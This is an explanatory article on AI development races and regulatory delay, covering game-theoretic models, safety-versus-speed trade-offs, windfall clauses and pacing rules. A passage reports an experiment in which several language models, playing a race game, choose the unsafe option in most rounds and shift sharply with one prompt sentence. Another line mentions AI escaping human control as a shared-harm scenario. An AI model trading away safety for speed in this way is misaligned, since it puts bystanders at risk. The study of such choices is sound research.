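# Arms races and regulatory delay in the development of dangerous technologies, with advanced AI as the main case

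## What are a technology race and a regulatory delay?

A technology race is a contest in which the first developer to reach a capability gains more than those who reach it later. The contestants can be states, companies or both. Such races concern governments when the technology is dangerous, because precautions tend to take time or money, and a developer who takes precautions may lose to one who does not. "Regulatory delay" can mean either that rules hold a technology back or that the rules themselves arrive late. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is the main current case of both a race and regulatory delay. In 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, 2026). Their companies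 have continued competing to build more capable systems.

### Arms races, races to be first and ordinary competition

Security scholars use the term "arms race" more strictly than the politicians and journalists who speak of an "AI arms race". In 1979, Michael Wallace reserved it for abnormally fast growth in the military spending of two or more countries at once, caused by their rivalry rather than by domestic politics. Military budgets ordinarily grow by 4 or 5 per cent a year after inflation, but in an arms race they grow by more than 10 per cent, and sometimes by 20 or 25. Standard examples are the naval contest between Britain and Germany before 1914 and the Soviet-American build-up of nuclear weapons.

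*Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) applies this definition to military AI and finds the spending far too small to qualify. US defence research on AI came to about $5 billion in the 2020 fiscal year, or 0.7 per cent of the Pentagon's budget. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the defence analyst Paul Scharre put AI's share at roughly 1 per cent and described an "adoption competition", in which the advantage goes to whichever organisation is best at using the technology. Budget shares are a poor measure of AI competition because private companies do most of the spending and a general-purpose technology has no single use to classify it by. AI development does resemble an arms race in that the United States and China have roughly comparable capabilities and each makes policy with the other in mind.

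A race to be first needs a finish line. In the space race it was landing on the Moon, and the US government's AI Action Plan cites that victory as its model. Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that AI has no finish line, and that leads in AI do not last because knowledge spreads. OpenAI said little about its methods when it released o1, its first "reasoning" model, in September 2024, but the release itself showed competitors that the approach worked. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model four months later.

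In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) accept one possible finish line: AI so powerful that whoever controls it could dominate everyone else. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this a "decisive strategic advantage". They note that without such a goal there is no race, just as there is no GDP race. Whether the goal exists depends largely on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors, which then do the same. If each generation speeds up the next, a lead of months could grow into one that nobody can close. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns and limits on hardware and electricity to prevent that. The DeepSeek episode doesn't settle the question, because it happened before AI did much of the research.

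Companies can feel pressure to hurry even in a race with no finish line. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes a perpetual race, in which companies keep trying to stay ahead of one another. It lasts as long as the companies are close together and being ahead brings an advantage, such as early access to scarce chips and researchers, or customers who find it costly to switch. But being ahead may not be an advantage overall. Latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn more about the market before they commit themselves, and some business scholars think this often outweighs the benefit of going first.

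Ordinary commercial competition has no finish line either, and the public usually gains from it. A price war, for example, hurts the companies involved but helps their customers. Competition also doesn't normally ruin safety. Drug companies hurry to market too, but regulators, courts and customers make an unsafe medicine expensive for its maker. The companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, chase revenue and customers like any other firm. Askell and colleagues doubt that regulators, courts and customers restrain these companies as effectively. Buyers cannot easily judge how safe a complex model is, and much of the harm would fall on people who never bought it.

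Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders a negative externality. Askell and colleagues give the example of a car with faulty brakes, which endangers pedestrians as well as the people inside. Suppose that a month of extra testing would cost a company $10 million and prevent $50 million of expected harm, of which $5 million would fall on the company itself. A company that considers only its profits would skip the testing and come out $5 million ahead, while everyone else would bear $45 million of expected harm. Liability law can make the company pay for harm to others, but only up to what it is able to pay, so the law is a weak deterrent when the harm would be catastrophic.

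### Three games of restraint

Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, explains how sensible rivals can end up with a result that none of them wants. Its central idea is the Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. Roussel and colleagues illustrate it with two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather sit together than apart. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium, because a friend who switched to the other shop would sit alone. An equilibrium is stable, but it isn't necessarily good for the players, and a game can have more than one.

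In the tables below, two developers, A and B, each choose whether to hold back for safety or to race. The first number in each cell is A's payoff, the second is B's, and higher is better. All the tables use the payoffs 4, 3, 2 and 0. They differ only in which payoff goes with which outcome, following the rankings in Oye's *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (1985).

The prisoner's dilemma takes its name from two suspects whose sentences depend on who informs on whom. Each does better by informing, whatever the other does, yet both would do better if both kept silent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use these numbers to lay out the case for racing, which they go on to reject:

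| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does. The same reasoning applies to B, so both race and get 2, when both could have had 3 by holding back. Mutual racing is the only Nash equilibrium. Promises to hold back do not help, since each side gains by breaking its promise even when it is certain that the other will keep its own.

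The remedy has to change the payoffs. A penalty of 3 points for racing would cut the reward for racing alone from 4 to 1 and the reward for racing together from 2 to −1, so a developer would do better to hold back whatever its rival does. With a penalty of 1.5, a developer prefers to hold back if its rival does (3 against 2.5) but still prefers to race if its rival races (0.5 against 0), which makes the game a stag hunt. Repetition can have a similar effect, because rivals who expect to meet again can punish racing in later rounds. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, analyses an indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma much as he does a stag hunt. Askell and colleagues warn that very rapid AI progress would make the contest more like a single round.

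The stag hunt goes back to Rousseau. All the hunters would rather share a stag than catch a rabbit. They can catch the stag only if everyone stays at their post, but any one of them can leave to chase a rabbit.

| Stag hunt | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Mutual restraint is now an equilibrium, and the best outcome for both. Mutual racing is also an equilibrium, because if one side races, the other does better by racing too. A's best choice depends on how much A trusts B to hold back. If A puts the probability of that at *p*, holding back is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, so holding back is better when *p* exceeds two-thirds.

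The remedy is therefore assurance, which means anything that lifts each side's confidence over the threshold, such as inspections, disclosures or a record of kept promises. It also helps to reduce the loss to a developer who holds back alone. If that developer gets 1 instead of 0, the threshold falls to one half. Jervis illustrates the effect of this loss with a hunter who will starve if he misses a meal. That hunter is likely to chase the rabbit even if he really likes venison and trusts his companions.

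In chicken, two drivers speed towards each other down the middle of a road. Whoever swerves loses face, but if neither swerves they crash.

| Chicken | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 2 | 0, 0 |

Here A should race if B holds back and hold back if B races. The game has two equilibria in which one side races and the other holds back, and each player prefers the one in which the other holds back. If *p* is the probability that B holds back, holding back is worth 2 + *p* to A and racing is worth 4*p*, so A should hold back only while *p* is below two-thirds. Trust now has the opposite effect, because the more confident A is that B will hold back, the more tempting it is to race. Askell and colleagues note this reversal for games of this type.

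If neither driver can tell what the other will do, the remaining equilibrium is for each to swerve with probability two-thirds. They then crash one time in nine and average about 2.67 points each. A traffic light could settle who yields. By letting one driver through at random and stopping the other, it would prevent every crash and raise the average to 3. Neither driver gains by ignoring it, since the one facing the red light gets 2 by stopping and 0 by going.

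Researchers disagree about which payoff table fits AI, and the answer may vary with the problem. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of test scenarios, classifies capability races as prisoner's dilemmas, the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt, and brinkmanship as chicken. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum revise their own table by lowering the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because a lead may not bring domination, and setting the payoff for mutual racing at 1. Racing and holding back are then equally good against a rival who holds back, but racing is still better against a rival who races. The revision therefore removes one motive for racing but gives neither side a reason to stop first. Roussel and colleagues, who model races formally, argue that the game itself changes as states come to fear losing control of AI more than losing to a rival.

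Some rivals would rather both race than both hold back. Oye calls this case Deadlock and repeats the advice to check for it before asking why cooperation failed, since no remedy can produce cooperation between rivals who have no common interest in it. People can also overlook the possibility of mutual restraint. In a 1903 British army memorandum that Jervis quotes, W. G. Nicholson assessed a railway contest with Russia near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. He considered Britain building alone, Russia building alone and both building, and he favoured building, but he did not mention the possibility that neither would build.

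### The security dilemma

States can end up in such contests without wanting anything that belongs to someone else. Jervis traces this to the security dilemma, in which many of the ways a state makes itself safer make other states less safe. Britain had long needed a strong navy to keep its shipping lanes open. But the same ships could raid any coast and cut any country off from its trade and colonies, so Germany had reason to fear them whatever Britain intended. When Germany built a powerful fleet before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, warned that German naval superiority would let the German army conquer Britain. Jervis thinks the British were right that the German navy was an instrument against them, but often failed to see how their own navy looked to the other side.

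Arbel and Tokson see the same trap in talk of an AI race, where each government takes the other's investment as a sign of aggressive intent and responds by investing more. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) doubt that China is currently racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, but think the American race narrative could push it to do so. They judge China by its public words and conduct, so they could be missing a hidden programme. Governments cannot count AI capabilities the way they count warships, and this uncertainty makes it easier to assume the worst.

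### Rules that hold back and rules that come late

"Regulatory delay" can mean deliberately slowing a technology's development, or it can mean that regulation itself arrives late. Delay in the first sense can take several forms. A moratorium is an agreed or legally required stop to a defined activity, for a fixed time or until conditions are met. In October 2025, for example, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. Licensing requires developers to get permission before they start an activity, so the delay lasts until they satisfy the regulator.

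Pacing slows the growth of capabilities without necessarily stopping it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for this in September 2026 to give safety research and institutions time to catch up. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model pacing with a safety threshold that rises at a steady rate, slower than the developers' top speed. In the model, developers who keep pace with the threshold run no risk of disaster. If a pause begins too late, systems already above the threshold continue to create danger until safety catches up.

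The other sense of regulatory delay is regulatory lag, the time between when a danger appears and when rules against it take effect. This lag can occur without anyone intending it. Askell and colleagues feared that slow, reactive regulation would fail for AI, partly because automated systems can do damage faster than people can respond, as trading algorithms did when they set off "flash crashes" in financial markets.

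Lag matters in the games above because a penalty changes the payoffs only once it applies. Until then, the rivals are still playing the original prisoner's dilemma. If their race does have a finish line, a rule that takes effect after someone has crossed it may change nothing. This is one argument for deliberate restraint, which can keep the technology from advancing while lawmakers write the rules.

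### The position in December 2026

The strongest publicly available models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best models that anyone can download come from Chinese companies and are some months behind. AI now writes most of the leading developers' code and does a growing share of their research. Rendall and colleagues consider this use of AI coding agents arguably an early stage of the feedback loop in which AI builds better AI.

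## Why would rivals cut safety to get ahead?

The game tables above let each developer either hold back or race. Real developers can take some precautions and skip others, and how many they skip may depend on how close their rivals are. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built a simple model of that decision, and much of the later work on AI races starts from it.

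### The lead divided by enmity

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, which stands for its talent, money and other resources. It chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so any increase in safety lowers the score by the same amount. The team with the highest score finishes first.

The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s*, the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster that ruins everyone. The other teams' safety levels don't matter because they never switch on an AI. In a disaster, every team gets a payoff of 0. If the AI is safe, the winner gets 1 and each losing team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins when enmity is 0, but when it is 1, a rival's safe victory is as bad for the team as a disaster.

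Suppose teams A and B know each other's capabilities, and A leads by Δ. If A chooses safety level *s*, B can overtake only by choosing a level below *s* − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of just under *s* − Δ. If B lets A win instead, it can expect (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. B does better by overtaking when *s* − Δ is greater than (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*. To stay ahead, A must therefore choose a safety level no higher than Δ/*e*, unless Δ/*e* is 1 or higher, in which case A can be completely safe. Armstrong and colleagues give the same result, that the winner's safety is the lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

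With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the winner's safety is 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. B could overtake only by dropping to zero safety, which would make disaster certain. If enmity falls to 0.5, the winner's safety rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40 per cent. B would then have to cut its safety to 0.3 to overtake, which would give it a payoff of 0.3, the same as it gets by letting A win (half of 0.6). If enmity is 0.3 or less, the leader takes no risk.

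Neither team in this model wants a disaster or misjudges its probability. Suppose teams A and B both start at complete safety, with A ahead by 0.3 and enmity at 1. B cuts its safety to just under 0.7 and takes the lead. A regains it with a tiny cut, B cuts a little more, and they continue until A's safety is down to 0.3 and B has none left to cut. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams could reach the same point through similar small steps.

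### Enmity, numbers and information

Before a race starts, nobody knows how large the lead will be, so the overall chance of disaster is an average over all possible leads. In the model, each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is high, capability matters much more than caution in deciding who wins. The table shows the chance of disaster when µ is 2, calculated from the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice*.

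| Capabilities that each team knows | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, not even its own | 0% | 0% | 20% | 60% |
| Only its own | 19% | 33% | 44% | 67% |
| Every team's | 23% | 42% | 45% | 67% |

Enmity raises the danger because a team that hates losing will cut safety further to avoid it. Adding teams usually raises the danger too, because the top two are likely to be closer in capability in a race of five than in a race of two. But when teams know only their own capability, adding teams can lower the danger, because only weak teams gamble on safety and they rarely win a crowded race. In that case, with enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3 per cent to about 1.3 per cent.

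Information about capabilities can raise or lower the pressure to cut safety. A team that knows nobody's capability, including its own, cannot tell whether a small cut in safety would change the result. The cut adds only a little to its chance of winning, and it adds risk in every case where the team would have won anyway. When capabilities are public, two nearly level teams know that a small cut could decide the race, but a team that is well ahead may feel less need to cut safety. With two teams, enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 1, the chance of disaster is 56 per cent when each team knows only its own capability and 42 per cent when the teams also know each other's.

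Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, question the assumption that the highest score always wins. In their two-state version, a higher score only improves the odds, and how much it does so depends on what they call decisiveness. By their formula, a score lead of 0.3 gives a 57 per cent chance of winning when decisiveness is 1, and 95 per cent when it is 10. They find public information more dangerous than private information only when decisiveness is high. Otherwise, the reassurance of learning that rivals are far apart outweighs the danger of learning that they are close. They expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology refines an existing one, and low when researchers are still searching for something that works. It isn't clear which describes frontier AI, so the model gives no general reason to keep capabilities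 secret. Secrecy would also make it harder for rivals to trust each other, as Armstrong and colleagues admit.

Safety warnings can also reveal a laboratory's progress to its rivals. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. Defenders learned what to fix, and competitors learned how far Anthropic had got. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a warning that proves the danger but contains nothing about the laboratory's progress. The warning gives a rival a new reason for caution, but also a reason to hurry, because dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects and the rival can infer that the laboratory is probably well advanced. The laboratories furthest ahead have the most to lose if rivals speed up, so they stay silent more often.

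In this model, paying laboratories to report produces more warnings, but over a wide range it also makes the rival more likely to speed up after each one. Ding proves that purely voluntary warnings lower the risk of an accident if the laboratory's only reward is a smaller chance of an accident that would hurt it too, because it would then warn only if doing so lowered that risk. In the real case, Ding notes, whether Anthropic's disclosure changed OpenAI's release schedule cannot be determined from public records.

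### Sharing the winner's gains

If enmity makes teams take risks, anything that makes losing less painful should make them safer. In 2020 O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, a promise by AI companies to donate a large part of any extremely large profits to good causes. They proposed it mainly for fairness. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) added the clause to the Armstrong model in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* and found that it also reduces the danger.

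Suppose that the winner gives away a share *t* of the prize. Let *d* measure how much the companies dislike the causes that receive it, on the same scale as enmity: 0 if they value the donation as much as winning the money themselves, 1 if it is as bad as a disaster. The companies then behave as if enmity were

*e* × (1 − *t*) / (1 − *td*).

If *d* is 0, pledging half the prize halves the effective enmity. In the earlier example, with a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the winner's safety would double from 0.3 to 0.6. If *d* is 0.2, safety would rise only to 0.54. In that case the winner's expected payoff would also rise, from 0.30 to 0.49, because the lower risk of disaster is worth more than the share of the prize it gives away. The loser's payoff would rise from 0 to 0.22. A pledge of about 75 per cent would bring complete safety and give the winner 0.85.

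Companies in the model therefore often have a selfish reason to sign. Before either knows who is ahead, two companies with enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 2 both do better by pledging the entire windfall than by having no clause, as long as *d* is no more than about 0.4. The more dangerous the race, the more they gain by signing. A leader already far enough ahead to be completely safe has no such reason, since it would give money away and get nothing for it.

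A company would also prefer to stay out while its rivals sign. Bova and colleagues address this by having the clause take effect only once every competitor has signed. Enforcement is harder, because a company that had just built transformative AI might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it. The model also assumes that the winner can divide the prize, which is more true of profits than of the military or political dominance a state might seek.

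Liability makes an unsafe launch more expensive. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats it as a complement to sharing, which reduces the reward for deploying first. No court could collect damages after human extinction, but according to the paper the threat of liability can still deter a company, because the same kind of failure could cause a smaller disaster that the company would survive and have to pay for.

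### A race of many rounds

The teams in the Armstrong model choose their safety level once. In *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), two developers choose between a SAFE and an UNSAFE move in every round. SAFE has a cost and advances the project at speed 1, while UNSAFE has no cost and is faster. In the main example, UNSAFE has a speed of 1.5, so a developer who always plays it finishes in two-thirds of the time that always playing SAFE would take. The developers share a modest income in each round, and whoever finishes first takes a much larger prize.

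A developer that plays UNSAFE may be caught, in which case it earns nothing that round. It may also suffer a setback that destroys all its gains, and the chance of this is proportional to the share of rounds in which it played UNSAFE.

Han and colleagues simulate developers as a population of 100 players who tend to copy whoever is doing better rather than work out the best strategy. Some players always choose SAFE, some always choose UNSAFE, and some start with SAFE and then repeat their rival's last move.

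In a short race, the prize outweighs everything else. A prize of 10,000 over 100 rounds is worth 100 per round, while the income from each round is only 4. Detection barely matters, since it only takes away a round's income. The next table shows a developer's expected payoff at a speed of 1.5, leaving out income and costs and counting the prize of 100 per round as 1. Values can exceed 1 because an UNSAFE developer collects the prize sooner.

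| Chance of a setback from always playing UNSAFE | Both play SAFE | SAFE against UNSAFE | UNSAFE against SAFE | Both play UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.20 | 0.60 |
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

The developers are in a prisoner's dilemma when the chance of a setback is 0.6. At 0.2, both gain if they both choose UNSAFE. At 0.9, choosing UNSAFE hurts them so much that in the simulation they mostly settle on SAFE without a rule requiring it.

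For any speed advantage *v*, developers do better as a group by choosing SAFE when the chance of a setback is above 1 − 1/*v*. Copying successful players leads them to SAFE only when that chance is above 1 − 1/(3*v*). When *v* is 1.5, the two thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. Regulation helps when the chance of a setback is between these thresholds. Above 0.78 it changes nothing because developers already choose SAFE, and below 0.33 it slows down developers who would have gained from going faster. With more than two competitors, the upper threshold rises, so regulation helps over a wider range.

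In long races, by contrast, the prize is so distant that the income from each round matters more. SAFE strategies then do well, and the risk of detection deters unsafe behaviour. Where setbacks are unlikely, developers may be too cautious, and Han and colleagues conclude that weaker monitoring would raise welfare in such cases.

"Welfare" here means the developers' average payoff. Han and colleagues also tried a version in which a setback hurts the other developers, and the thresholds for a short race stayed the same. Neither version counts harm to customers or bystanders. Two investors might accept a 20 per cent chance of losing everything in return for 50 per cent more speed, but they have no right to accept it on behalf of other people who could be killed. The conclusion that regulation does harm below 0.33 therefore holds only for setbacks that harm only the developers.

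### Experiments with people and language models

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a version of this game online. They recruited 471 participants, of whom 340 finished, and their main analysis covers 338. Each participant ran an imaginary company against one competitor and chose SAFE or UNSAFE each round. SAFE moved the company forward 1 step and UNSAFE moved it 1.5. UNSAFE also earned more points, 2.4 against a SAFE rival and 2 against an UNSAFE one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for SAFE. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2.

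The winner could still lose everything in a setback. The chance of one was the share of rounds in which the winner had played UNSAFE, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. Participants chose UNSAFE 64.0 per cent of the time when the maximum was 10 per cent, 55.8 per cent when it was 60 and 56.4 per cent when it was 90. The researchers had preregistered a prediction that people would be more careful at 90 per cent than at 60, but the data did not support it. Participants' general attitude to risk, measured in an earlier gambling task, did not predict their choices either.

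At its main setting, the evolutionary model for this game predicts UNSAFE rates of 99, 98 and 2 per cent in the three groups. People chose UNSAFE less often than predicted when the risk was low and far more often when it was high. The prize rule may explain some of this, because a player with even the smallest lead won all 100 points. In a nine-round race in the 90 per cent group, a player who chose UNSAFE once against a rival who never did would win with only a 10 per cent chance of a setback. That player would score about 99 points on average, compared with 59 for staying level.

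The rival's behaviour was a better predictor of what people did. Among players who had just played SAFE, the odds of choosing UNSAFE were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played UNSAFE. Players who were behind also chose UNSAFE more often. When both players had just played SAFE, the odds of choosing UNSAFE were about a third higher for each step a player was behind.

This second finding, the one in the paper's title, is fragile. It came from an unplanned analysis, only just reached statistical significance (*p* = 0.048), and was no longer significant when the researchers excluded the player's first move. Among players who had just chosen UNSAFE, the pattern disappeared or reversed. The rules also gave players who were behind a good reason to choose UNSAFE. Only winners could suffer a setback, so someone who expected to lose could collect the higher UNSAFE payments at no risk.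 Fear of falling behind may have played a part, but players who were only trying to maximise their payments would have behaved the same way.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same game. They compared the first five rounds of 420 records of one player's moves, 60 for each model, with the same rounds in the records of 340 people.

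| Player | UNSAFE choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

Most of the models also varied much less than people did. Pham and colleagues sorted most of the records into eleven common patterns of play, all of which occurred among the human participants. For GPT-5-nano, 95 per cent of the records fell into three mostly SAFE patterns, and all of Claude Opus 5's records fell into two patterns. In races without any added personality, Claude Opus 5 chose UNSAFE almost always when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high, which is closer to the sharp switch in the theory than anything people did.

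When Pham and colleagues' prompt described the company's executive as a risk-taker instead of someone who avoids risk, UNSAFE choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. It's also uncertain how well the models followed the game. In a separate check, a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but correctly updated the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time. The seven models in the comparison did not take that test. Their choices are better read as responses to a particular prompt than as evidence of a settled attitude to safety. If a company let AI agents make decisions of this kind, the choice of model and a sentence in the prompt might matter more than the size of the risk.

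Games like these can test whether a mechanism in the theory appears when real people make the choices. The human experiment supports one such mechanism, that people tend to respond to a rival's risky move with one of their own. It cannot show how much competition itself increases risk-taking, because nobody played alone. The percentages also can't be applied to companies. The participants had a few pounds at stake for about 20 minutes, and they could not talk to their rival, lose customers or face a regulator. Companies decide over months or years, through boards, engineers and lawyers, and their mistakes can hurt other people.

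### How far the assumptions hold

In all of these models, caution slows developers down. Roussel and colleagues, for example, describe safety as a tax on capability. But safety doesn't always reduce capability. A Google DeepMind paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), gives the example of AI models that reason in writing before they answer, which improves their performance and makes them easier to oversee. The paper also accepts that other safe designs perform worse, and recommends measuring the loss in realistic conditions.

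Making safety easier to achieve would help in the Armstrong model. But a developer can also use an easier precaution to go faster at the same level of risk, much as a driver with better brakes may take corners faster. The *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, a tool from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, lets users explore what happens after a breakthrough that makes many AI systems safe with little effort. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* concludes that technical safety research alone may not be enough.

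Speed can also reduce safety even if nobody skips a precaution. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that safety researchers need time with each generation of AI, both to study its risks and to use it as a research tool. If development goes twice as fast, they have half as long before the next generation arrives. In the Armstrong model, each team chooses its own safety level, so the model does not include this shared loss of time.

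The single prize is a stronger assumption. AI companies earn money throughout the race, and a company that comes second this year can lead the next. Han and colleagues allow for income along the way, and their results change a good deal when that income outweighs the final prize. A company can also become more careful as its systems become more dangerous, or less careful as a rival catches up. Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing comes closer to this, because its developers choose how fast to advance instead of picking one safety level for the whole race.

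The models also differ in who suffers when things go wrong. In the Armstrong model, a disaster ruins every team, so a team that is behind has some reason to let a careful rival win. In the main version of the race by Han and colleagues, and in the experiments, a setback hurts only the careless developer, so nobody has to worry about a rival's mistakes. AI could fail in either way. A faulty product mostly hurts its maker and users, while an AI system that escaped human control could hurt everyone.

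Emery-Xu and colleagues find that when the loser's carelessness can also cause the disaster, the race becomes more dangerous as the loser contributes more of the risk. Safety is then a public good. Each state bears the whole burden of its own caution but gets only part of the benefit, so both provide too little safety.

None of these models gives a payoff to people outside the race. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the winning team accepts a 70 per cent chance of disaster because it would rather take that gamble than lose. Someone who didn't care which team won would want complete safety, and would give up nothing to get it in the Armstrong model, which has no penalty for finishing later.

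## How much faster do rivals go than they would under a common rule?

A company can also make AI safer by developing it more slowly, which gives safety researchers more time. Several economists have built models in which companies choose their speed. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares three AI companies that each choose their own speed with the same three under a common rule, which limits every competitor equally.

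In Gan's main example, the racing companies take 18 months to cover a stretch of AI development that would take 69 months under the rule they would choose together. The chance of a catastrophe along the way is 75 per cent in the race and about 6 per cent under the rule. These figures are illustrative. Gan chose the inputs to describe one scenario, taking several from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, and did not estimate them from data.

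### What a month of delay is worth

The model covers the takeoff period, the time between AI that automates software engineering and AI that surpasses top human experts in every field. Each company has a stock of compute (chips, data centres and electricity) that doubles every six months. At full speed, half of this compute goes to making its models more capable, 5 per cent to safety research and 45 per cent to serving customers. Gan keeps the safety share fixed, so a company that slows down moves compute from capability research to serving customers.

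Quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of progress. But better models also speed up research, and by the end of the period the same compute yields progress ten times as fast as at the start. A company going at full speed therefore needs about 15 months to get halfway and 3 more to finish. If it halves the share of its compute that goes to research, it finishes only about four months later, because it has more compute by the time it reaches the difficult stages.

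The danger in the model is a catastrophic failure or loss of control of AI. Gan measures it as a hazard, the rate at which a catastrophe occurs, given that it has not occurred yet:

hazard = (danger of current models + danger of each advance × pace of advance) × e^(−safety knowledge)

Both dangers grow as models become more capable, but safety knowledge reduces them. A year of safety research at the usual share cuts the hazard at every later stage by about 64 per cent. The cumulative hazard, *H*, is the total hazard over the whole period, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). At full speed, *H* is 1.39 and the probability of catastrophe is 75 per cent. Three-quarters of the cumulative hazard falls in the last three months.

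Delay lets researchers learn more before each new stage, but it also exposes people for longer to the dangerous models that already exist. Gan calls the net reduction in cumulative hazard, *H*, from one more month of delay "the value of a month". At full speed, the extra knowledge from a month's delay would lower *H* by 0.108, and the extra exposure would raise it by 0.026. The value of a month is therefore about 0.083, allowing for rounding, which would reduce the probability of catastrophe from 75 to just under 73 per cent. In the main example, each further month of delay lowers *H* by less than the one before.

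A month of delay can also do more harm than good. If safety researchers learned nothing from the extra time, delay would only prolong exposure to the risk, and neither racing companies nor a common rule would slow development.

### Three reasons to hurry

A catastrophe at any of the three companies destroys them all. If there is none, each company keeps its ordinary business, and one also wins a prize, commercial leadership, worth three times as much as that business. Discounting, the contest for the prize and the hazard externality push a company to go faster than is good for the group or for itself in the long run.

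A month of delay lowers a company's expected payoff by 0.25 per cent through discounting, the preference for getting money sooner. If the company was level with its rivals, falling a month behind them lowers the expected payoff by 2.5 per cent. Each month of head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by about 1.08, so a company with a year's lead over two rivals who are level with each other wins 55 per cent of the time, compared with a third if all three were level.

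The hazard externality is the danger that one developer's speed creates for others. If one of three companies waits a month, it reduces only the hazard from its own models, which is a third of the total. Its two rivals benefit from that reduction as much as it does, but it ignores their benefit.

A racing company that delays by a month therefore loses 2.75 per cent and gains only a third of the value of a month. It will wait only if the value of a month is at least three times 2.75, or 8.25 per cent. Under a common rule, all three companies wait together, so the whole industry's hazard falls and each company's odds of winning stay the same. Waiting is then worthwhile whenever the value of a month is above 0.25 per cent.

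In general, with *N* companies, a monthly discount rate *r*, a contest of strength *κ* and a prize that makes up a share *π* of the industry's total value, the companies settle at the speed where the value of a month, *V*, satisfies

racing: *V* = *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

common rule: *V* = *r*

In the main example, *N* is 3, *r* is 0.25 per cent, *κ* is 0.075 and *π* is one half, so the racing threshold is 33 times the other threshold. Gan then removes the motives one at a time. The figure of 37 months in the table follows from Gan's formula for arrival dates.

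| Situation | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race with all three motives | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Race without the hazard externality | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Race without the contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

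Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 per cent, which closes 91 per cent of the gap between the race and the common rule. If the hazard externality is removed first, removing the contest closes only 39 per cent. The average over the two orders is 65 per cent. The order matters because the two motives multiply each other. A company that counts only a third of the hazard acts as if every gain from speed, including better odds of winning the prize, were three times as large.

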